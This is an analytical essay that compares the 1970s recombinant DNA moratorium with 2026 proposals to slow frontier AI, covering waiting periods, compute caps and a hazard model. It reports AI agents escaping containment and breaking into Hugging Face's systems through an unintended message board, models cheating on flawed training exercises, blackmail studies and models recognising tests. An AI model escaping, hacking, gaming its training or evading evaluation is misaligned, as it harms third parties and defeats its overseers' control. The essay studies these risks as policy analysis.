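Some of the reassuring evidence came from ordinary bacteria. At Asilomar, two British scientists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. That June, they published their studies of what happened to K-12 in the human gut. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn K-12 into a dangerous microbe. Curtiss (1977), who had at first argued for tighter restrictions, had also come to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless.

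The most direct test used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at NIH put polyoma DNA into weakened *E. coli* and gave the live bacteria to mice. In March 1979 they reported that the mice had not become infected. They had finally tried the kind of experiment that people feared, though with only one virus.

The 1974 letter had also asked scientists to defer this kind of experiment, since it joined DNA from an animal virus to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Fredrickson later wrote in the preface to his memoir that the rules "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to find out the actual risks.

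NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially in December 1978, before the polyoma results were published. It lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted the least risky ones. It also added a formal procedure for future changes, and then revised the guidelines about every three months. According to Talbot, experiments that assessed the risks provided some of the scientific support for these changes. By 1983 laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones, and nobody had demonstrated a hazard.

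### What needed the pause

The pause probably helped most by getting scientists to agree on common rules. Berg's decision to postpone his own experiment in 1971 did not stop other laboratories from planning similar ones. After the 1974 letter, everyone was supposed to stop the same experiments at the same time, so a cautious scientist was less likely to fall behind. The conference also gave the field a deadline to reach agreement.

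The pause contributed much less to knowledge of the risks. Anderson and Smith could have studied ordinary K-12 without the pause. Curtiss built chi-1776 after it ended, though the discussion at Asilomar and the rules that followed gave researchers a reason to want such a strain. Scientists could do the polyoma experiment only once they were allowed to do that kind of work again.

Basic research also changed the risk estimates. At Asilomar, scientists did not know that many animal genes contain extra sequences called introns, which bacteria cannot remove. Such a gene usually cannot make its normal protein in *E. coli*, so simply transferring it is less dangerous than some participants feared. Talbot describes the discovery of introns as a product of recombinant DNA research. A longer ban on the whole technique could have delayed the discovery that made the technique seem safer.

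The graded restrictions let most experiments continue while researchers improved the safeguards for riskier ones. This part of the slowdown produced more technical safety work than the moratorium did.

### Criticisms of the process

Berg chose the final participants, nearly all of them molecular biologists. Few had worked with dangerous microbes. When Anderson asked members of one expert panel whether they had handled organisms that could cause epidemics, they admitted they had too little experience. The activist group Science for the People wrote to the conference, arguing that the field could not regulate itself wisely and that the public should take part.

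This narrow membership probably made agreement easier, but it did not settle the matter for people outside the field. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT. Its review board, whose members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor, heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended allowing the research under slightly stricter rules. NIH later added more members from outside science to its advisory committee. Yi also notes the criticism that the conference focused on technical risks and left out broader ethical and social questions.

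Scientists clearly overestimated the hazards, at least for ordinary experiments with K-12. Strict containment cannot explain the good safety record, because it continued after NIH relaxed the rules. But LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee, argues in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that caution was reasonable given what scientists knew in 1974.

Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee delayed the research by two or three years at most. He thinks the main problem from 1976 to 1978 may have been the lack of a clear procedure for changing the guidelines, more than their initial strictness. Even Maxine Singer, an early advocate of caution, complained by early 1979 that NIH was relaxing them too slowly. A slowdown can therefore last longer than the evidence justifies unless its organisers decide in advance how to ease it.

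### How the conditions compare with frontier AI

Fewer organisations can build a frontier model today than could do recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, but the biologists had common funders. NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for most of the American research, so a scientist who broke the guidelines could lose their grants. France's research funding agency also applied the moratorium when it reviewed grants in summer 1974. AI companies have no common funders, and the leading developers are mostly rival companies based in competing countries.

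Commercial pressure was also much weaker at first. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1975 that the technique had no practical application, though Stanford had filed a patent in November 1974, during the moratorium. Boyer's work led to the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In the race to produce insulin that followed, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules. Congress considered 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 but passed none, so private companies could mostly choose whether to comply. AI companies already earn money from their models, so their situation is more like the insulin race than the 1974 moratorium.

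Forbidden experiments were hard to detect because a scientist could do one in an ordinary laboratory. Compliance relied on researchers wanting to publish their results and keep their funding. Training a frontier model is easier to notice from outside because it takes so much compute. However, companies can keep their research methods secret, and an international AI agreement would need its own methods of verifying compliance.

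The evidence of danger is stronger for AI than it was for recombinant DNA. The biologists worried about hypothetical organisms, whereas AI models have already broken into another company's systems. These incidents do not show that a catastrophe is likely, but the false alarm over E. coli K-12 is only weak evidence that fears about AI are exaggerated too.

Safety researchers could also do a lot during a pause in frontier training. They could study existing models and improve monitoring, much as biologists studied ordinary K-12 and built chi-1776. But some questions about more capable models would remain open until someone built one, just as the polyoma question did until someone put the virus's DNA into bacteria. The AI test would be harder to do safely, because a more capable model might recognise that it is being tested or look for a way to escape, which a bacterium cannot do.

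## The 2026 calls to pace the frontier and what the extra time is for

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published AI's first prominent counterpart to the biologists' letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including Bengio and Elon Musk, asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.

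They wanted companies and independent experts to use that time to agree on shared safety protocols. Outside experts would audit the protocols, and any system that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would help governments set up regulators, track large stocks of chips, write liability rules and fund safety research.

No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, before the six months were over. Some of the governance work went ahead anyway. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, and in November the UK government held an international summit on AI safety and set up what is now the AI Security Institute. The shared protocols never appeared. For most of the year after the letter, no company released a model much more capable than GPT-4, but nothing obliged anyone to spend that time on protocols.

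Six months was also far too short to meet the standard the signatories set. Nobody can yet show beyond a reasonable doubt that a very capable model is safe, so a pause that lasted until someone could do so would still be in effect.

### From the July letter to the November essay

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers published the next major letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026. Over 1,000 people signed it, according to the AI Futures Project. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The stated reason, quoted by Reece (2026), was that society "may need the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

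An incident at OpenAI soon made the request look more urgent. During internal security tests, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped their containment environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had told them to do this. Vonk (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents that communicated with each other, 700 of which joined the attack. The agents used a message board that OpenAI had not intended them to have. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models with access to the board for months and noticed only after the break-in.

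In August OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. On 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that voluntary slowdowns should become "commonplace" until the industry has safety standards. Deutscher (2026) summarises his reasons in *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown*: today's safeguards may not be enough for future models, researchers still understand little of how models work, and monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable.

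Three days later *Fortune* reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

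In his first essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the OpenAI incident, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. Musk replied that "Dario is right", and Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing down, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

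On 30 November he followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines possible legislation and describes what Anthropic has done voluntarily. He still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

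### What Amodei would do with the time

Amodei thinks the question about any slowdown is how people would use the extra time. In September he wrote that if researchers used an extra year or two to advance alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

He names four areas of work, which Ball (2026) describes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. The table's last two columns are illustrative judgements, not his.

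| Work | What it includes | Kind of method | What one or two years could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational excellence | Monitoring agents, isolating them, removing faults from training exercises and data | Partial | Developers could fix most of the faults they already know about |
| Alignment | Training models to behave well | Mostly partial | More experiments on which training carries over to new situations, perhaps with some theory of why |
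| Interpretability | Understanding what happens inside a model | Partial tools now, a principled method if understanding becomes complete | Better tools for audits, but probably not full understanding |
| Testing and evaluation | A wider range of tests, since capable models can hide problems | Partial | Better coverage, unless models recognise the new tests too |

Almost everything on the list is a partial method, but partial methods can still help because some of the failures of 2026 had ordinary causes. Anthropic attributed its recent incidents partly to faulty training exercises that it had failed to filter out, and described the filtering as "reasonably diligent, but not well enough". In one experiment that Vonk describes, its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises with known loopholes. By the end, 40% of the model's attempts involved some form of cheating. Finding and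 repairing such loopholes is slow, dull work that many people can do in parallel, and a company in less of a hurry would probably do more of it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei's position amounts to the claim that operational excellence and moderate caution can make AI risk acceptable. He agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but doubts that the best current practice comes anywhere near what superintelligence would require. He also complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that it can all go well.

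Of the items on the list, interpretability could do the most to answer him. Amodei concedes that researchers understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside models, but he estimates that one to two years of focused effort could improve this a great deal. Pachocki does not expect researchers' limited understanding to change in the near future. They may have different levels of understanding in mind. One or two years is about right for developing a tool that finds the cause of most incidents, which would be a great improvement, but it is probably too short for the full diagnostic scan that Amodei described in 2025.

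The list also leaves out methods designed from the start to give strong assurance. Scientist AI, the kind of proofs Dalrymple and colleagues want, and theories of how agents reason would all benefit from two more years, perhaps more than evaluation would. Anthropic has little reason to plan other people's research, but if the extra time goes only to what frontier companies already do, the field will end the slowdown with better partial methods and about as many principled ones as before.

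Ball objects instead that all four kinds of work produce knowledge that stays inside the company. That is too strong, since Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research, including the study of cheating. But Amodei admits that Anthropic's long risk reports are limited because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

### Whether 2023 was too early

Amodei says that a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act as coherent agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment risks was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

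He is right about much of the alignment research. Work on GPT-4 would not have shown how 1,200 agents behave when they find a way to talk to each other. The results on blackmail, on models that recognise tests, and on the loss of readable reasoning all came from later models.

The comparison with bacteria works less well for research that needs serial time. In 2022, interpretability researchers mapped a circuit in a small model that was weak even for its day, and they later applied the techniques they learned to larger models. Research on the theory of consequence invariance, or on whether neurons are readable, did not need a model that could deceive anyone, so someone who spent six extra months on it in 2023 would have been six months further along in 2026.

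It also works badly for governance, which made up most of what the 2023 signatories asked for, including shared protocols and independent outside auditors. Amodei's first two steps in September 2026 are outside evaluators inside every frontier company and common safety standards among companies in democratic countries. Neither requires a model that acts as an agent. If companies had agreed on auditors in 2023, evaluators might have been in place when OpenAI's agents found their message board.

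Amodei's argument shows that time in 2026 is more valuable for studying models than time in 2023 was, but not that the earlier time was worth little. Waiting until models are informative is also risky, because by then they may be close to dangerous. He estimated that capable agents could be able to cause a catastrophe in 6 to 12 months, which left researchers little time to study them first. Adding one or two years would give researchers between 18 months and three years, or two to five times as long. That is a good reason to slow down now, but also a reason to have slowed down earlier, since people in 2023 could not have known how wide the gap between informative and dangerous models would be.

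### Does safety research need the frontier to keep moving?

If better models make better research subjects, slowing their development might slow safety research too. Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, made this argument against a pause in a September 2023 essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*.

Belrose argues that alignment researchers improve their methods by trying them on real models and seeing what goes wrong. Before capable language models existed, researchers had little to test their ideas on and, in Belrose's view, made poor progress. On this argument, a pause would put them back in that position, and they might tailor their methods too closely to whatever models existed when it began. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended, and capabilities might jump faster than researchers could follow.

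Amodei and Belrose reach different conclusions, but both think that safety research needs capable models. Amodei thinks that developers have now built them, and that researchers are short of time to study them.

The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Amodei on this point. Kutasov and colleagues still lack a full explanation of why their training against blackmail works, even though the models they studied are now old. Outside researchers are further behind. Vonk reports that METR investigated the OpenAI incident but was not allowed to question the unreleased model that led the attack. Lack of access held METR back, and a more capable model would not have helped.

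Faster progress can also take tools away, as it has begun to do with the monitoring of written reasoning. Researchers who depend on frontier models for new material also have to keep replacing methods that those models have made obsolete. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (July 2025) that racing would make effective technical safety research less likely, which is nearly the opposite of Belrose's claim.

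Carlsmith adds that objections to restraint have to engage with the possibility that AI will kill or disempower everyone unless people significantly restrain its development to give alignment research more time. Objecting because this seems too unlikely to matter is a different disagreement. Anyone who accepts the possibility has to show more than that safety research would go more slowly during a pause, because slower research over a longer period can still achieve more in total.

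Whether it does depends mainly on the jump at the end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI will become dangerous in 12 months. A month of safety research is worth 1 unit in the first six months and 2 units in the last six, because by then the models are more like the dangerous ones. During a complete stop, it is worth only half a unit, because researchers have nothing new to study.

| Plan | Months until danger | Safety research done |
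|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 12 | 18 units |
| 12-month stop, then normal speed | 24 | 24 units |
| 12-month stop, then double speed | 18 | 15 units |
| Half speed throughout | 24 | 36 units |

The stop is worse than doing nothing if developers catch up at double speed afterwards, even though it still delays the danger by six months. Belrose raises this serious concern. But if developers do not make up the lost time, the stop is better than no slowdown, even though safety research runs at half its usual rate or less for a year.

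Half speed does best because researchers spend twice as long with each generation of models, including the most informative ones. They might run out of useful things to do with each, but even if their output fell by half in the second part of each stretched period, the total would be 27 units, still the highest in the table.

Belrose's objection is therefore much stronger against a single pause than against pacing. It is also a reason to prefer Carlsmith's standards that apply again at each new level of capability, since researchers would get new models and time to study them. The table does not show whether anyone could keep development at half speed, which is the main difficulty for most proposals.

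### What the companies have committed to

Anthropic's firmest commitment is to embedded evaluators. People from outside organisations such as METR work inside the company permanently, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic made the commitment in September and had begun working with evaluators by the end of November.

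The evaluators' contract lets them publish findings without Anthropic's editorial control. According to Vonk, the company may remove material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, but may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Vonk is concerned that Anthropic chooses the evaluators and writes the contract. This matters less than it would for a one-off audit, because a permanent evaluator who resigned in protest would attract attention. But a regulator would normally choose its own inspectors.

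Evaluators improve risk evaluation but do not themselves slow development. They could confirm that a company had kept a promise to wait, which outsiders could not otherwise see.

In the November essay, Amodei also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he notes is a matter of degree. Anthropic has for years used its models to write code for filtering data, and he sees no problem with that. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which builds the next, without human understanding or intervention. AI cannot do this yet, and he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let it. To draw a line between the two, he suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

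That would require a law. In the meantime, Anthropic is trying a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

Because the promise covers only capability research, safety researchers can use and study the new model from the first day. For two weeks they have a better assistant than their colleagues in capability research do, an advantage that a complete stop in training would not give them.

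The weak point is that safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. Pachocki says that OpenAI plans to develop better safeguards by building an automated AI researcher. Such a system could probably improve capabilities too, and the July signatories wanted the power to pace recursive self-improvement. A rule about what a model may work on during the waiting period depends on the evaluators to check what it works on.

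Anthropic is also delaying a training run for at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wants the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and to improve its alignment. Amodei says that no security incident prompted the delay. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that more than 100 additional engineers will move to safety work.

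OpenAI announced a similar step for its next flagship model on the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Landymore's (2026) *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. Neither he nor Brockman has said what the first limit would be or how anyone would measure it.

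### How much time these measures buy

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he decides that this was too generous and that slowing to 85 km/h would have been a more accurate comparison.

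He assumes that it takes six more generations of Claude to reach the point where nobody can stop an AI from taking control, and that all progress stops during each wait. He regards both assumptions as generous. On those assumptions, the trial's 14-day wait would add 6 × 14 = 84 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

But progress would continue, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accounted for this using a model of AI progress. The table gives his median estimates, which he describes as highly uncertain.

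| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposed for legislation | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 14 days | Trial at Anthropic | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| Six-week delay to one training run | Announced by Anthropic | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities, probably a slight underestimate |

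The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Under Amodei's suggested wording, the wait would apply only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could try to avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

The six-week delay does so little because research continues while the training run waits. Amodei calls it "very substantial in a race", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may set Anthropic back considerably against its competitors and yet barely change when dangerous AI arrives. It may still be worthwhile, because a company that secures its weights before training a model protects that model from the start.

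Amodei argues that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, but the only delays he puts numbers on would add between a few days and five months, by Lifland's estimates. The rest would have to come from an agency that lengthened the wait, or from another part of his proposal, which would let the government block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. He has not estimated how much time this power would add, which would depend on how strictly officials used it.

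Lifland thinks even two years would be too few, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown even if AI speeds up safety research as the companies hope. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he concludes that such a long slowdown probably requires an international agreement. He supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and he prefers limits on companies' AI research compute over the power to block unsafe models.

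Neither Amodei nor Lifland can point to a measurement that supports his estimate. Amodei's one or two years would be about right if most of the danger came from faults like badly filtered training exercises. If safety depends on a theory that nobody has yet, Lifland's many years look more realistic, and the work on Amodei's list would leave much of the risk in place. Carlsmith's advice to prepare for several levels of difficulty suggests doing the short-term work now without assuming it will be enough.

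Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He argues that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, unconditionally. Anthropic answers in its revised scaling policy that the least careful developers would then set the pace. That is a better argument against stopping for years than against waiting 60 days. Anthropic already accepts a six-week delay to training, which it calls very substantial, so it could probably survive a longer wait for at least one model, and the field would learn what a developer loses by waiting that long.

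Other critics suspect Anthropic of seeking an advantage for itself. Amodei wrote in September that people accuse the company of regulatory capture because it supports regulation. Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example through rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

Parts of the plan deserve the suspicion. Mandatory risk assessments and licensed testers cost a large company proportionally less than a small one. The September plan would also have companies agree on limits to the rate of progress, which would require an exemption from antitrust law. Competitors who agree to slow down can also agree to keep prices up, so any exemption would have to be narrow.

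The waiting period is hard to explain as self-interest. As Anthropic has worded its trial, the wait applies to models that advance the frontier, so it holds back whoever is ahead and lets the others catch up. Amodei also opposes two things that a company seeking only to shield itself would have asked for: using a federal law to stop states from passing stricter ones in most areas, and protecting companies that comply with that law from being sued.

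## How much safety a delay buys: compute limits and a worked model

Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies spend on AI research than let a government block unsafe models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published in November 2026 by his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, is a detailed plan for such a limit. Larsen and Dean want AI companies to disclose how they use their compute and outside auditors to check the figures. Companies would then cap the share of compute used to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year.

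They call this "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover", so they would use the year to put a more durable policy in place. How much safer a year would make the world depends on safety productivity, meaning how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. Gan uses an economic model to show what different values of safety productivity would imply.

### Disclosing and capping research compute

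Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and which model and data it used. People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The full version of the plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), suggests publishing the totals every two weeks.

In the example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research, 19% serving customers and 4% in other research, such as safety. With pacing, capabilities research falls to 19%, while serving customers rises to 51% and other research to 11%. Most of the rest runs misuse monitors or sits idle.

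Any work that improves capabilities at all counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This rule makes it harder to relabel ordinary research as safety work, but a safety project that also improves capabilities would have to compete for compute under the cap.

In each disclosure, companies would describe about 30 of their other research projects so that outsiders could spot mislabelled ones. The projects would be chosen at random, with each one's chance of selection proportional to the compute it uses. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry real penalties. They think their basic method would not withstand the pressure to cheat during a slowdown, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

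In August the AI Futures Project had suggested a different way to handle mislabelling. Companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research, and would have to publish the safety research's code and results. A company that used the safety compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But companies might keep their most advanced methods out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to frontier models. The group therefore suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5% and raising it once the rules work.

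The cap covers all capabilities research because delaying only the large training runs would let other improvements pile up. Lifland calls this a software overhang. When regulators approved a run, the developer could use all these improvements at once, and in the meantime someone could steal them.

### How a 15% cap could add about a year

The AI Futures Project measures the delay from an early baseline. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, at which point a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate.

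A rough calculation shows why the delay would be about a year. It uses Gan's assumptions, which may differ from those of Larsen and Dean. A cut from 64% to 15% leaves capabilities research with less than a quarter of its compute. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, research goes about half as fast. Work that takes 18 months at full speed would take 36 if it stayed at half speed throughout.

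They would speed up from half speed as the company's total compute grows. If it doubles every six months, then after about a year 15% of the new total equals 64% of the old one. With this growth, the work takes about 27 months, a delay of 9 months. If research speed responds more strongly to compute, rising with its three-quarters power, the delay is about 11 months.

Auditing errors would shorten the delay. If a company could secretly use another 6% of its compute for capabilities research, the true share would be 21%, and the delay would fall from 9 months to about 7.

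### Making researchers use older models

A regulator could instead limit which models do the research. The AI Futures Project's best guess at such a rule would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. At first this would slow progress less than a compute limit. It would have more effect later, when progress is so fast that a nine-month-old model is much weaker than the newest one.

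A model-use lag also delays when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would probably get new models before the company's own capability researchers, which would give society more time to respond. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object, since the lag would slow research only a little if they are right.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a much shorter lag, close to Amodei's waiting period. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of a model's exact weights with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing for at least 10 days, rising to perhaps 90. It could keep training the model during the wait. annawang decided against blocking further training because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing. The wait may need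 to grow over time because some problems, such as how large groups of agents behave, take longer to show up.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge compute caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better. They would ideally combine them, because a cap slows progress immediately and a lag has more effect in the long run. Lifland points out that both need similar audits. To enforce a lag, an auditor has to know that the company isn't running its newest model on hidden chips, or getting another firm to do the research.

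The main argument for a lag over a fixed cap is that a fixed cap adds most of its time while AI is still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and would prefer more time later, when progress is more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) similarly argues for caps or taxes that governments can adjust, rather than pauses, because nobody can predict exactly when the critical period will come.

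### Gan's model: two kinds of hazard

Gan's model accounts for a downside of late delay, which is that people spend longer alongside dangerous AI systems. It covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over this period, which lasts 18 months at full speed.

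A lab divides its compute, *K*, among capabilities research (share *x*), safety research (share *s*) and customers. At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which protects against the current model and all later ones. In Gan's main scenario, three equations govern what happens:

speed of capability growth = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

monthly growth of safety knowledge = *a* × 0.086 × (½ + ½√(*s*/0.05))

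monthly hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*)

In the first equation, φ(*F*) is how productive AI research is when the lab has a model of capability *F*. It rises tenfold over the takeoff period because better models do better research. In the second, *a* is safety productivity, scaled so that *a* = 1 is the value Gan fits to the AI Futures Project's guesses. At that value and the usual 5% share, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

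The last equation gives the rate at which catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, would occur. It contains two kinds of hazard:

- **State hazard**, *h*(*F*), is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. It accumulates with every month of use.
- **Step hazard**, *k*(*F*), is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes.

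Gan compares state and step hazards to the dangers of climbing a mountain. A climber faces cold and thin air (state hazards) every day spent high up, and risks a fall (a step hazard) on every stretch climbed. A slower climber spends more days in the cold but covers the same distance. Slowing AI development therefore increases total state hazard and leaves total step hazard unchanged, unless people use the time to learn something that lowers both.

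### The 57-fold reduction

Gan supposes that a regulator promises to cap risk at 0.0492 a month across three companies, or about 1.6% for each, and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months. The limit on delay represents the risk that a foreign rival catches up, although *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the US has room to slow down because it has about nine times China's AI compute. With the 12 months added, the takeoff period can last at most 30 months.

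Without any safety knowledge, the last model in the scenario would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. At that constant rate, catastrophe would occur after about 11 days on average. Reducing the hazard to 0.0492 a month means dividing it by about 57, or halving it 5.8 times.

Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety progress needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half rises only with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety. If the lab puts all its compute into safety, 20 times the usual share, it therefore makes safety progress only 2.74 times as fast. This limits the speedup much as serial time does.

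At that top speed, one halving takes 2.9 months and all the required halvings take at least 17.2 months. Learning half as fast would double the total to 34.4 months, longer than the 30 available. The halvings fit within 30 months only if safety productivity is at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57, times the fitted value. If it might be lower, no rule lets the regulator guarantee both promises. Even 0.57 may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no compute for developing the AI.

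### Starting late and repeating the same path

A lab can get close to that minimum by spending the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then following its original AI development schedule a year late.

Growing compute makes this possible. Suppose the lab starts with 100 units and would normally use 50 for capabilities research. A year later it has 400, so the same 50 units are only 12.5% of the total. It can match every later month of the original schedule in the same way. If compute grows at rate *G*, a lab that starts τ months late needs only the share *x*₀e^(−*G*τ), because

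*x*₀e^(−*G*τ) × *K*(τ + *u*) = *x*₀ × *K*(*u*).

The left side is the late lab's research compute *u* months after it starts developing, and the right side is the compute it would have used at the same stage without the delay. The lab can use the difference for safety research.

Under this plan, the lab can keep both promises if safety productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value, about 21% above the minimum of 0.57. Most of the gap comes from step hazard, which the minimum does not include. At the end of the takeoff period, step hazard is as large as state hazard, so the lab needs one more halving.

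At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe over the whole takeoff period, compared with 75% for full-speed development in the scenario. The real improvement would be larger than this comparison suggests, because the 75% assumes the higher, fitted productivity, and full speed is more dangerous when safety research is less productive. At the fitted productivity, the plan leaves only a 2% chance.

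Customers get nothing for 30 months. Gan puts their loss at 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but 100% over the first two. The five-year figure is much lower because most of the value comes in the later years, when models are better and there is more compute.

If a regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, it could choose a much easier plan. The lab would spend 7.5 months on safety alone, then give 21% of its compute to capabilities, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. Customers would lose 4.1% of the value over five years, but they would still lose about half of it in the first two years. The risk would be 8%, because this plan does just enough to meet the risk ceiling.

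The model leaves out how the lab pays for its chips. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months whatever the rules, but a company with no customers for 30 months would struggle to finance that. This makes the cheaper plan more realistic, though it also begins with 7.5 months without customers. A public subsidy might cover the shortfall.

### The inputs are judgements

Nobody has measured safety productivity, as Gan acknowledges. The scenario's main figures come from the AI Futures Project, which gave them "for the sake of example": an 18-month takeoff period, a 75% chance of takeover at full speed, a 40% chance with strict risk assessments, three frontier companies, and about a year for China to catch up.

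Gan derives the fitted productivity from the fall in the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, treating strict risk assessments as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start. During the pause, safety research continues at its usual share and compute does not grow. Total hazard at full speed is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. If each month of the pause removes 8.3% of later hazard, 12 months leave about 36% of it, or 0.493. The pause itself adds 0.018, bringing the total to 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% chance.

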